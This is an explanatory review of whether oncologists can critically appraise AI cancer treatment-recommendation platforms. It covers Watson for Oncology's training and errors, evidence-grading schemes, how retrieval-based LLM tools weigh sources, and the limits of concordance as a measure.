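# Can oncologists judge the advice of AI treatment-recommendation platforms? Competence, training and safe use

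## What does it mean to appraise an AI treatment recommendation?

An AI treatment-recommendation platform ("platform" for short) is software that takes the details of a patient with cancer and proposes, ranks or compares treatments. Hospitals have tried such platforms for about two decades. The newest ones run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language, and they reach far more doctors than earlier ones.

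Makers and medical societies generally leave the final decision to the oncologist. *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026), from the American Society of Clinical Oncology's ASCO AI in Oncology, reports that a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist and a surgeon spoke about AI in their specialties at the 2026 World Conference on Lung Cancer, and all three held that the clinician remains responsible for the decision. Patients seem to want the same. In *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026) surveyed 475 people in the UK, most of them current or former cancer patients, and 84% said that keeping health professionals involved would make AI more acceptable.

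All of this assumes that the oncologist can check the platform's advice. Critical appraisal means judging whether evidence, or advice based on it, is sound and applies to the patient. An oncologist who cannot do this adds little by approving the platform's recommendation.

### How oncologists choose a treatment

The choice of treatment depends first on the tumour. Its stage, meaning its size and how far it has spread, largely determines whether the aim is cure or control. Biomarkers, measurable features such as the oestrogen receptor (ER) or the protein HER2 in breast cancer, indicate which drugs have a target to act on. The choice also depends on the patient's fitness, including age, heart and kidney function and other illnesses, and on what the patient is willing to go through.

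For each combination of these, the oncologist consults clinical trials, ideally ones that assigned patients to treatments at random, and guidelines, in which expert panels turn trial results into recommendations. ASCO and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, each publish a well-known set. *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations* (Duwe, Mercier and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost every cancer patient also gets a recommendation from a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a treatment plan for each patient, at the outset and again during treatment.

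Appraising a recommendation is hard because cancer treatment changes so quickly. In Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Onqo Health setzt auf KI gegen Fehler bei Krebstherapien*, the Cologne oncologist Thomas Elter recalls that 25 years ago the standard chemotherapy changed about every five years; today one immunotherapy drug alone is the subject of about 3,500 studies. A Medscape article carried by Boston 25 News in September 2026 cites a count from the journal JAMA, in which 26 cancer medicines won regular approval between 2006 and 2010, and 115 between 2021 and 2025. Ann Karnstedt, who runs the company Elter co-founded, told the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger that some guidelines were out of date the day they appeared, because a new drug had been approved between writing and printing. Tumour boards also have less time for each patient. Elter says they used to discuss 10 to 14 complex cases an hour and now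 see up to 50 or 60 patients, for roughly a minute each. Elter and Karnstedt sell a platform and so have a reason to exaggerate the problem, but the approval figures also suggest that treatment is changing faster.

### Three kinds of platform

Expert-trained recommenders give other doctors access to the judgement of one group of specialists. An early one, OncoDoc, led the user through a decision tree built from breast cancer guidelines and displayed the path taken. The best known was Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and discontinued in January 2022. Duwe and colleagues attribute its failure to several causes, including difficulty extracting the right facts from medical records and reliance on US guidelines and a single hospital's patients.

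Other platforms still use this approach after Watson. The publisher Elsevier sells ClinicalPath, and describes in *Where clinical expertise becomes clinical guidance* how a national committee of US physicians reviews new approvals and trial data every quarter and agrees on what belongs in each treatment pathway. According to the product page, *ClinicalPath*, the platform covers over 95% of the most common cancer cases. In Germany, Elter's company Onqo Health offers Easy Oncology, which matches a curated collection of guidelines, approvals and trials to the individual case. The company says that about two-thirds of German oncologists use it. Onqo Health gets most of its money from the pharmaceutical industry.

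Outcome models instead estimate what will happen to a patient under each treatment and leave the choice to the user. With Predict, an online tool for early breast cancer, the user enters details of the patient and the tumour and sees what proportion of similar women would be alive up to fifteen years after surgery with different combinations of treatment. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) describes the third version, built from 35,474 English cases with a Cox model, a long-established statistical method for relating patients' characteristics to their rate of death. Predict is AI only in a loose sense, but a doctor has to judge its output in much the same way as an AI platform's.

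The ArteraAI Prostate Test is closer to what most people mean by the term. It combines digital images of a man's biopsy with his clinical data, and for men at intermediate risk it predicts whether adding a short course of hormone therapy to radiation will help. The evidence is expressed in hazard ratios, which divide the rate of an event, such as the spread of the cancer, under one treatment by the rate under another. A ratio below 1 favours the first treatment. Artera reports that in a trial of 1,719 men, the hazard ratio for adding hormone therapy was 0.64 overall, 0.34 among the 673 men whom the test marked as likely to benefit, and 0.92 among the other 1,046. The confidence interval for the latter group runs from 0.59 to 1.43, so it is compatible with no benefit and with a fairly large one. According to Artera, the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised a related product, ArteraAI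 Prostate, for sorting patients by risk. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that, as of October 2026, no AI tool had approval to determine how a patient with lung cancer should be treated.

LLM tools answer a doctor's typed question from literature and guidelines. In May 2025 ASCO launched its Guidelines Assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini models, draws only on ASCO's guidelines and cites them (Google Cloud, 2025). OpenEvidence uses NCCN guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. It has added a Memorial Sloan Kettering database of genetic changes in tumours that can guide treatment, and by September 2026 it had 1.12 million verified users among US clinicians of all kinds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Doximity, a competitor, is adding ASCO's guidelines to its own assistant (Blau, 2026, *ASCO Guidelines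 Coming to Doximity Ask*).

It is debatable whether all of these tools recommend treatment. In The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology*, ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, insists that the Guidelines Assistant is a "guideline discovery tool" and not clinical decision support. On that view, the tool finds the passage, and the doctor reads the original and considers whether it fits. The distinction seems thin in practice, because a doctor who describes a patient and gets back the name of a drug regimen has in effect received a recommendation. The European Society for Medical Oncology, in *ESMO guidance on the use of large language models in clinical practice* (2025), sorts LLM tools by whether they serve patients, professionals or background systems, and warns against unsupervised or unvalidated use of any of them.

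### Four tasks, one patient

A hypothetical 78-year-old woman with mild heart failure has just had surgery for stage II breast cancer that is ER-positive and HER2-negative. A platform reads her record, recommends chemotherapy followed by hormone therapy, cites a supporting trial and estimates her chance of being alive in ten years. Appraising this advice involves checking the patient data, checking the cited evidence, judging whether that evidence applies to her, and deciding how far to trust the platform.

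Appraising a recommendation starts with checking the patient data behind it. Suppose the platform took the tumour's grade (how abnormal the cells look) from the biopsy report, which gave grade 3, but the pathologist who later examined the whole tumour called it grade 2. The recommendation would then be for a more dangerous cancer than the one the patient had. Colliver and colleagues describe a design that would make such errors easy to catch. The software first displays the stage, grade and biomarkers it has inferred, then bases its recommendation on a weighted combination of them, so a clinician who corrects the grade can see how the advice changes. Few clinical tools work this way yet. Without that display, the oncologist has to check the chart, and missing facts are harder to notice than wrong ones. For example, if the patient's heart failure is recorded only in a scanned letter that the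 software never read, nothing on the screen will reveal the omission.

To appraise the cited evidence, the oncologist opens the trial and checks whether it reports what the platform attributes to it, whether it assigned patients at random, and whether it measured survival or only the time until the cancer came back. The oncologist also works out what the size of the effect means for the individual patient. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for recurrence would lower a ten-year risk of 40% to about 34%, but a risk of 10% only to about 8%, and a two-point reduction may not be worth months of chemotherapy. Even a genuine citation does not show what evidence the platform left out or gave less weight. Watson linked to the literature but did not show how much weight it gave each study, a problem Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) criticized in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support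 system*.

Even a flawless trial may not apply to a particular patient. Suppose the trial enrolled women up to the age of 70 with healthy hearts, and the patient is 78 and has heart failure. Some chemotherapy drugs damage the heart, so she is at greater risk from them, and she has fewer years in which to benefit. How much of the trial's result applies to her is a clinical judgement, and she may have her own views about it.

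The last thing to appraise is the platform itself. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Mihaela Aldea, the medical oncologist on the lung cancer panel, stressed that a patient must resemble the population in which an AI test was developed. *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival* (Vreven, Verheul and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Predict on the records of 101,282 Dutch women. Overall, both came within two percentage points of the actual ten-year survival of 76.8%. Version 3.1 was more accurate than version 2.2 in most subgroups, but not among women like the one in the example, who are over 75 with stage II, ER-positive, HER2-negative tumours. In that group, 33.8% were alive after ten years, while version 2.2 had predicted 42.6% and version 3.1 had predicted 46.0%.

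Predict gives no range of uncertainty with its estimates, so a user would have to know about this beforehand. Even then, the user could not tell whether Predict overstates or understates the benefit of chemotherapy, because the Dutch records did not include causes of death. If the unexpected deaths came from heart disease and old age, chemotherapy would help the patient less than the estimate implies, but if they came from breast cancer, it may help her more.

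These tasks require different kinds of knowledge. Anyone with the chart can check the data. Doctors have long called reading a trial and judging its fit "critical appraisal". Deciding how far to trust the platform also requires AI literacy, which means knowing enough about how AI systems work and fail to use them with judgement. None of these tasks can be done in the minute per patient that Elter describes.

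### Following advice and rejecting it

Automation bias is the habit of accepting automated advice without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence. In the example, the oncologist knows about the heart failure but orders the recommended chemotherapy anyway, assuming the software has allowed for the condition. The opposite mistake is to reject good advice, for example by refusing the hormone therapy because the chemotherapy was a poor recommendation.

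Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Counting how often doctors accept advice does not measure this. A doctor who accepts everything from a platform that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but will catch none of its errors. To measure appropriate reliance, an experiment has to give clinicians both right and wrong advice and record what they do with each.

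Tupasela and Di Nucci imagine one case in which Watson recommends the best treatment and the doctors prefer a worse one, and another in which the doctors' choice is the better one. In both cases the doctors see only that they disagree with the recommendation, so they need enough information to work out which case they are in. Colliver and colleagues argue that doctors lack this information when a platform's reasoning is hidden, and can only rubber-stamp its advice or reject it outright.

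### Who counts as inexperienced

The worry about inexperienced oncologists goes back to the same 2020 article, in which Tupasela and Di Nucci wrote that such doctors "may lack the training and understanding" of Watson's workings to examine its evidence critically. This was a conjecture. They drew on documents and on 14 interviews in Denmark with policy-makers, hospital administrators, IBM representatives and doctors, and did not test whether oncologists could tell good advice from bad. Some of the Danish doctors hoped instead that a platform might help colleagues with less expertise than their own. Both could be true, because the doctors with the most to gain from advice may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

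The article does not define "inexperienced", a word that could describe both trainees and qualified oncologists working outside the tumour types they usually treat. The makers of LLM tools clearly have the second group in mind. Google Cloud says community oncologists need expertise across many cancer types, and Samyukta Mullangi, an oncologist and vice president at OpenEvidence, describes often being the only oncologist in the building, "covering every tumor type".

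The two groups would probably have difficulty with different parts of the 78-year-old woman's case. A trainee might underestimate the risk of chemotherapy to her heart, yet be up to date on breast cancer after a recent rotation. A lung cancer specialist covering the breast clinic would spot the heart problem at once and read the trial competently, but might not know that a later trial had contradicted it. Seniority is little help in deciding how far to trust the software, since someone with thirty years in oncology may never have had to ask how well a prediction model performs in women over 75. Results from trainees therefore cannot be assumed to apply to experienced generalists, or vice versa.

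## How do platforms weigh evidence, and how much can the user see?

A treatment recommendation depends on how much each piece of evidence counts. For the 78-year-old woman with breast cancer and heart failure, the evidence might include a large trial in younger women, a small trial in women over 70, a cancer registry and the opinion of experienced colleagues, and these may well favour different treatments. Expert panels face the same problem when they write guidelines. They publish the grades they give the evidence, so their guidelines are a useful standard for judging platforms.

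### How expert panels grade evidence

Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, such as survival, the panel rates its certainty about the treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies, which compare patients who happened to get different treatments, usually start at low. The panel then lowers the rating if the studies had flaws in their conduct, conflicting results, patients unlike those in question or too few events for a precise answer, or if unfavourable results probably went unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large. After rating the evidence, the panel decides whether to make a strong or a weak recommendation, which also depends on harms, costs and what patients want.

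Cancer organisations have their own schemes, and two of these deal only with mutations.

| Scheme | What it rates | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| NCCN categories | The evidence behind a recommendation and the panel's agreement on it | 1: high-level evidence, at least 85% of the panel in favour; 2A: lower-level evidence, same agreement; 2B: lower-level evidence, 50% to 85% in favour; 3: major disagreement |
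| ESMO Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale | How much a treatment helps patients | A to C where the aim is cure; 5 down to 1 where it is control |
| OncoKB, from Memorial Sloan Kettering | How well a mutation predicts response to a drug | 1: US regulators recognise the link in this cancer; 2: expert guidelines do; 3: clinical evidence in this cancer, or a link known from another; 4: biological evidence only; R1 and R2: resistance to the drug |
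| ESCAT, from ESMO | How ready a mutation is for use in choosing a drug | I: ready for routine use; II: promising, size of benefit unknown; III: benefit in another cancer or with a similar mutation; IV: laboratory evidence; V: tumours shrink without clear benefit to patients; X: no evidence |

A drug can do well on one scheme and badly on another. If a large trial firmly establishes that a drug adds three weeks of life, the drug may earn NCCN category 1 but a low score from ESMO. The mutation schemes take account of tumour type because it can affect how well a drug works. Drugs that block the mutated BRAF protein shrink many melanomas, but given alone they rarely shrink bowel cancers with the same mutation.

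Grading evidence still requires judgement. Two panels can grade the same trial differently, and an NCCN 2A label does not show whether the "lower-level evidence" was a small trial or the panel's own experience. But the grade is public, so oncologists can see how the panel rated the evidence and decide whether they agree.

### The same two studies, opposite advice

A small invented example shows how much can depend on the weights. Two studies compare treatments A and B. A randomised trial finds a hazard ratio for death of 0.80, which favours A, and a registry study finds 1.15, which favours B. Statisticians combine hazard ratios by averaging their logarithms, so that a halved rate and a doubled rate cancel out. If *w* is the weight on the trial, then:

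ln(combined hazard ratio) = *w* × ln(0.80) + (1 − *w*) × ln(1.15)

With a weight of 0.8 on the trial and 0.2 on the registry, the combined hazard ratio is 0.86, and a platform using that ratio would recommend A. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the ratio is 1.03, and the platform would recommend B by a small margin. The recommendation changes from A to B when the trial's weight drops below about 0.39.

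Either set of weights can be defended. Reviewers who pool studies usually weight each one by its precision, which favors large registries. If the standard error of the log hazard ratio is 0.10 in the trial and 0.065 in the registry, this method gives the trial a weight of 0.3 and the registry 0.7. But a precise estimate can still be biased. Doctors may have given A to sicker patients, who would have died sooner on either treatment, which is why a panel using GRADE would start the registry study at low certainty and rely more on the trial. But the registry may be the only source that includes many 78-year-olds with heart failure. A careful reviewer might not average the two results until someone had explained why they disagree.

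Two platforms with these different weights would make opposite recommendations and cite the same two papers in support. An oncologist who checked both papers would find that each platform had cited them correctly.

### How Watson for Oncology arrived at its advice

Outsiders know more about how Watson for Oncology was built than about how most other platforms were built, thanks to journalists and to studies co-written by IBM staff.

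By December 2015 the system had taken in nearly 15 million pages of text, including more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks, and it added about 10,000 articles and data on 100 trials every month, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a study by a Bangkok hospital and IBM, explains that the software searched this text for articles that matched a patient's characteristics and the treatments under consideration. The collection also included NCCN guidelines.

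The recommendations depended on training cases, which Suwanvecho and colleagues call the system's source of "ground truth". Each case described a patient by attributes such as other illnesses, organ function, tumour characteristics and earlier treatment. The breast cancer module had 270 cases. Andrew Seidman, a breast oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering and one of Watson's lead trainers, described the procedure in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation*. For each case, the doctors and Watson separately scored the possible treatments green (recommended), yellow (for consideration) or red (not recommended), then compared scores. Most disagreements were between yellow and green, but the team dreaded those between red and green. Seidman said the doctors were usually right, though occasionally they decided that Watson's choice was better.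 When Watson got a case wrong, engineers and oncologists looked for the cause and altered the system.

*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, published in Scientific American, describes one of these sessions, which reporters from STAT, a health news site, watched in 2017. Five IBM engineers met with three oncologists, who had to colour the options for patients whose bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence". The doctors still had to assign colours, and they did. A guideline panel could have made the recommendation and attached a low grade to it, but Watson used the same green for options based on a randomised trial and options based on three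 doctors' experience.

Seidman said openly in The ASCO Post's *Computer Based Support May Allow Physicians to Spend More Time* that Watson drew on randomised trials where they existed, and that for patients whom no trial would have enrolled, the hospital had "a very unapologetic bias" towards teaching its own practice. This seems reasonable, because a specialist who has treated hundreds of people with a rare cancer knows things that no trial has measured. A doctor elsewhere may welcome the specialist's opinion, provided the doctor can tell that it is an opinion.

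The screen did not make that easy, and published descriptions of the colours conflict. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, which tested Watson on 250 cases, defines "recommended" as strongly supported by evidence. *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani, Rui and colleagues) defines it as following Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferred approach. IBM funded this second paper, a review, and employed two of its authors, so its definition probably reflects how the company understood its product.

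Accounts also conflict over the role of the papers shown beside each recommendation. An IBM illustration in The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* shows Watson ranking treatments by the level of supporting evidence, as curated by Memorial Sloan Kettering. But STAT reported that the ranking came from the doctors' training, and that Watson searched the literature separately for supporting studies. STAT's version fits better with the accounts of the training cases from Seidman and the Bangkok study. If it is right, the training had already determined the choice, and the papers were background reading. Some users had a different impression. A chest specialist at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of two US hospitals that had adopted the system, told STAT that patients there heard it described as "a worldwide consultation".

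### The 2018 disclosures

A year later the site obtained slides that Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented inside the company in June and July 2017. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), the slides put much of the blame for Watson's bad advice on its training. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases of patients made up by the doctors and engineers. There were few cases, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer among the eight cancers listed. Nobody had asked a statistician how many were needed. Some of the resulting advice departed from NCCN guidelines.

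In one example from the slides, Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label carried a prominent warning that it could cause fatal haemorrhage and should not be given to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the suggestion came up during system testing and concerned no real patient. The documents contain no mention of harm to anyone. IBM said it had since improved the software through 11 releases in a year.

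The hospital also defended the synthetic cases. It said it had started with historical records in 2014, but these reflected old treatments, and IBM found that invented patients could reflect current standards. That is a fair point. The main weakness is probably that the answer attached to each case came from one or two people, rather than that the patients were invented. Real records would have brought in more doctors' choices, but Watson would still have been trained on choices, and STAT had reported in 2017 that the training did not teach it which patients lived longer. Users had little chance of finding any of this out. In February 2017 IBM's website still described analysis of "thousands of historical cases", and later that year Seidman spoke of a mixture of real and made-up ones.

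An oncologist who knew about the bleeding could have caught the bevacizumab error, because the warning is on the drug's label. Other cases are less clear-cut. Suwanvecho and colleagues asked a panel of experienced oncologists to judge treatments without knowing whether Watson or the hospital's doctors had chosen them. For one patient with stage IV lung cancer, the panel rejected Watson's combination of cisplatin, pemetrexed and bevacizumab because of bleeding risk and cost. For another, aged 70, it accepted the same three drugs and rejected the doctors' choice of palliative radiation. The same trials presumably supported the combination both times, but they applied more closely to the second patient than to the first.

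### The argument about hidden weights

Tupasela and Di Nucci criticised Watson for citing studies without disclosing how it ranked them. Cancer trials differ in quality, funding source and the populations they enrolled, so anyone who bases a recommendation on them has to give some more weight than others. National guideline panels do this by debating the studies. Watson also had to weigh them, but IBM did not publish the criteria, so a doctor could agree with every linked paper and still not know why one had counted for more than another. IBM's website also gave no history of the software's versions, although *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* reports updates every one to two months. What a doctor had learned about how Watson weighed evidence might therefore be out of date within months.

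In a 2017 pilot at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, oncologists entered 31 virtual patients into IBM's Watson and compared its advice with Danish best practice. The advice matched in about a third of cases, was somewhat similar in another third and was completely different in the rest. The hospital did not buy the system. Discussions between the oncologists and IBM produced two explanations for the differences, that IBM had coded the platform to US guidelines and that the algorithm favoured US studies. One doctor complained in an interview that the people who scored the literature for Watson were "very biased towards USA studies", including some that Europeans would throw out.

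The Danish doctors, for their part, trusted Nordic studies more because Nordic countries register every cancer patient and can link the registers to treatment records. That is a good reason to trust a Danish registry for Danish patients, but a weaker reason to discount a well-run American randomised trial, since randomisation deals with a bias that complete registers cannot remove. The pilot does not settle which side weighed the evidence better. It does show that doctors, in this case specialists at Denmark's leading hospital, can notice an unfamiliar weighting when they have a strong view of their own to compare it with. With only 31 invented patients, it supports few other conclusions.

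Dutch researchers studied Watson's weighting from outside by comparing its advice with guidelines. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) invented 190 patients to cover every branch of the Dutch guideline on chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, and entered each one into Watson. In 69 cases (36%), Watson recommended a treatment that the Dutch guideline did not, but on this question its advice always stayed within the American NCCN guideline, as the Danish doctors had suspected. This seems to conflict with the internal slides, which describe departures from NCCN. However, Keikes and colleagues had deliberately picked a topic on which guidelines are clear, and doctors' personal preferences probably matter more where they are not. The method requires a research team and a lot of data entry, so a doctor in clinic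 can't use it.

Tupasela and Di Nucci thought IBM could "easily" fix the problem by publishing its scoring and ranking criteria. Emani and colleagues report that Watson's users also asked for an explanation of how it scored and ranked the options. But if STAT was right about the training, there may have been no scored list of studies. The most informative disclosure would then have been, for example, that two named doctors had chosen this option for patients of this kind, with or without a trial to support them. Tupasela and Di Nucci also accept that openness and fairness are separate, since a platform could publish bad weights.

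Members of a tumour board can question how a colleague weighs the evidence, although the board does not publish its weights either. If a surgeon says "I never trusted that trial", a colleague can ask why, and ask again if the answer is poor. Seidman himself conceded that a consultation with Watson lacked this give-and-take.

### Outcome models

Outcome models can be much more open about their weights, because the weighting is part of a formula. Predict, the breast cancer tool, combines a woman's underlying risk with the effect of each treatment in pooled randomised trials. Leaving aside deaths from other causes, the calculation is roughly:

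survival with treatment = (survival without treatment)^(hazard ratio)

If 70% of similar women would be alive at ten years without chemotherapy and the hazard ratio from the trials is 0.80, the estimate with chemotherapy is 0.70^0.80, or about 75%. If the developers had relied on less favourable trials, with a hazard ratio of 0.90, it would be about 73%. A doctor who thinks the trials overstate the benefit for a woman of 78 can therefore calculate how much that would change the estimate. Few doctors will do this in a clinic, but a statistician or a guideline panel can do it for them.

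The ArteraAI Prostate Test is harder to examine because part of its input is an image. During development, software learned which patterns in biopsy images went with good or bad outcomes. Those patterns are stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that don't correspond to anything a pathologist would name. Users therefore can't pick out a weight to dispute, though they can check how the patient groups defined by the test fared in trials.

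### LLM tools: retrieval, ranking and generation

Many LLM tools for doctors rely on retrieval-augmented generation. *CLEAR* (2026), a paper on how LLMs handle conflicting medical sources, describes this as supplementing what the model learned in training with evidence fetched when the user asks a question.

A typical system first cuts guidelines and papers into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a doctor types a question, the software converts it the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It often re-ranks them and keeps only the best few. The LLM then receives the question and these passages and writes an answer that cites them.

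Each of these steps affects how much a study counts, although nobody sets a weight for it. A paper outside the collection is not counted, and neither is a passage that just misses the cut. Closeness of meaning is also a poor guide to quality. If a doctor asks about chemotherapy for a 78-year-old with heart failure, a report on one such patient may match the question more closely than a trial of 3,000 women that never mentions the heart. Developers can correct for this by ranking sources by type, but the user will not usually know whether they have. The model's training also affects the answer. *CLEAR* notes that LLMs may fail to use relevant evidence correctly even after retrieving it, and that combining retrieved evidence with what a model has already learned is still an open problem.

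The order of the documents an LLM reads can change its answer. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six LLMs 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one document that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. The models averaged 82.5% accuracy when the correct document came first and 71.4% when it came second. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. When the models saw only the incorrect document, accuracy fell to 42.5%, and their confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong.

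These were small models that anyone can download, the questions were about general health, and the documents were ordinary web pages, so the percentages should not be applied to commercial oncology tools. The effect also varied widely between models, with Phi-4 losing about 19 points when the order was reversed and Qwen3.5-9B only two. Stronger models may do better. But a doctor who sees one answer with two correct citations cannot tell whether the other order would have produced different advice.

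Repeated reports of one trial, which are common in oncology, can also distort how a platform weighs evidence. A large trial may publish its first results, then five-year and ten-year follow-ups, then an analysis of older patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that LLMs give too much credit to several reports of the same trial when they check a medical claim. As the title indicates, identifying the reports as related does not solve the problem. The study instructs the model to group reports by trial and not to count them as independent. In the invented example above, suppose the registry had produced three papers and the trial one. Counting each paper equally would put three-quarters of the weight on the registry and give a combined hazard ratio of 1.05, in favour of B.

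### Asking the tool how strong the evidence is

A doctor might ask the LLM to grade its evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 downloadable models on medical claims, each with one of four evidence grades. The grades the models stated were no better than chance. A simple statistical method that read the models' internal activity did better, scoring about 72 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. However, it relied largely on wording and did not carry over to other topics or grading schemes.

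This test was hard, and perhaps unfair, because the models saw each claim as a bare sentence without the study it came from. An oncologist would struggle to grade evidence from that too. About 96% of the graded claims also came from a single database of trial reports, and Tayebi Arasteh graded these by ranking the trials against each other for quality. A tool with the full paper might do much better. The result is still a reason not to trust a stated grade without checking it, particularly when the tool does not give the grade's source. A grade that the LLM composed while writing its answer may have no basis, but it can look the same on the screen as a grade that a panel assigned and the tool copied from an NCCN guideline.

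The same goes for the reasons an LLM gives. If the doctor asks why the answer gave more weight to the trial than the registry, the LLM will produce a fluent explanation, perhaps that randomised trials are more reliable. It generates this explanation in the same way as the original answer, so the explanation can be medically sound and still not describe what led to the recommendation.

Some developers have tried to make the ranking explicit. *Med-R³* (2025), a method for training medical LLMs to use retrieved documents, sorts evidence into six levels, from meta-analyses and systematic reviews at the top, through randomised trials, cohort studies, case-control studies and case reports, to background information and expert opinion at the bottom. A user who knew a tool worked this way could at least predict how it would treat the trial and the registry. But this ranking is much cruder than GRADE,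 because it places a badly run randomised trial above an excellent cohort study and doesn't account for whether either study enrolled patients like the woman in the clinic.

### What makers disclose

The list of sources is usually the easiest disclosure to find in commercial tools, and its usefulness depends on what those sources are. For ASCO's Guidelines Assistant, expert panels have already done most of the weighing of evidence, and a doctor can look up the panel's grade in the original guideline. OpenEvidence also draws on individual studies, so if a new trial contradicts a guideline, the system has to resolve the conflict, and the list of sources does not show how.

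*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a lung cancer platform from China. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. According to the paper, the platform draws up five candidate treatment plans and lists standard care separately. It links each piece of evidence to a candidate and records whether the evidence supports that plan, limits it or leaves the matter open. It does not combine different kinds of evidence into a single score. For a 68-year-old with a suspected recurrence who depended on oxygen because of lung disease, the platform put cautious local radiotherapy first, kept more intensive treatment as an option if further tests allowed it, and named supportive care as the fallback.

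The paper calls its ranking of plans "heuristic" and cautions that the top plan is not necessarily the best one clinically. It also says that the intermediate numbers are not calibrated estimates of risk or benefit. The study did not evaluate evidence grades. An oncologist using the platform can see which sources support or count against each plan, which is more than Watson offered, but must still decide how much weight to give each source for the patient.

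## Does agreement with specialists show that the advice is good?

An oncologist who cannot see how a platform weighs evidence will probably still see its concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matches the specialists' choice. IBM relied heavily on this measure. In IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* (2017), the company's deputy chief health officer wrote that Watson agreed with expert physicians "in the vast majority of cases".

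### From 93% to 49%

The best-known result comes from Manipal Hospital in Bangalore, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported 93% concordance between Watson's advice and the decisions of the hospital's tumour board on 638 breast cancers. *Use of a cognitive computing system* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017), from Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, reported 73% concordance in colon cancer but only 49% among 185 patients with advanced stomach cancer who had not yet had chemotherapy. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson, in which concordance ranged from 23.2% to 95.8%. The lowest figure came from only 95 Korean patients with breast cancer, and the highest from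 only 24 Chinese patients with ovarian cancer.

Much of this variation has little to do with the quality of Watson's advice. Shin and colleagues gave two reasons for the stomach cancer result. Korean doctors routinely used a combination containing the drug S-1, which American doctors did not use, and Korea's national insurance did not cover a trastuzumab combination. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also found that local use of S-1 lowered concordance, which was 54.5% in 235 patients with stomach cancer in Qingdao, China. Fifty-five of them had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, a combination Watson did not offer, and adding it would have raised concordance to 77.9%. Watson marked the multidisciplinary team's treatment "not recommended" in only 16 cases, while in 91 others the treatment was missing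 from its options.

Low concordance can also reveal a real fault. Wu and colleagues describe a Korean study in which concordance for metastatic bowel cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the national insurer began to pay for biologic drugs. The doctors had switched to the newer drugs, while Watson still ranked the older chemotherapy first. A reader could not tell this case from the one in Qingdao by the percentages alone.

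The figure also depends on which patients the researchers include. At Manipal, the odds of agreement for patients aged 75 and over were less than 1% of the odds for those under 45, so the overall 93% is little reassurance about the 78-year-old woman with heart failure. In Qingdao, Tian and colleagues left out 63 patients whose cases Watson did not cover. If these had counted as disagreements, concordance would have been 43%. A study in Daegu, South Korea, reached 87% in stomach cancer, but *The Fidelity of Artificial Intelligence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* shows that the study left out patients who had chemotherapy before surgery and those whose advanced cancer had progressed after earlier drug treatment. Doctors probably want a second opinion most often for patients like these.

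### Coiera's criticism of the Manipal study

In *Journal Review* (2018), Enrico Coiera, who wrote a textbook on health informatics, went through the Manipal paper as a peer reviewer would. He first noted that the study had left out four rare kinds of breast cancer because Watson had not been trained on them, so the study's result could not apply to breast cancer as a whole.

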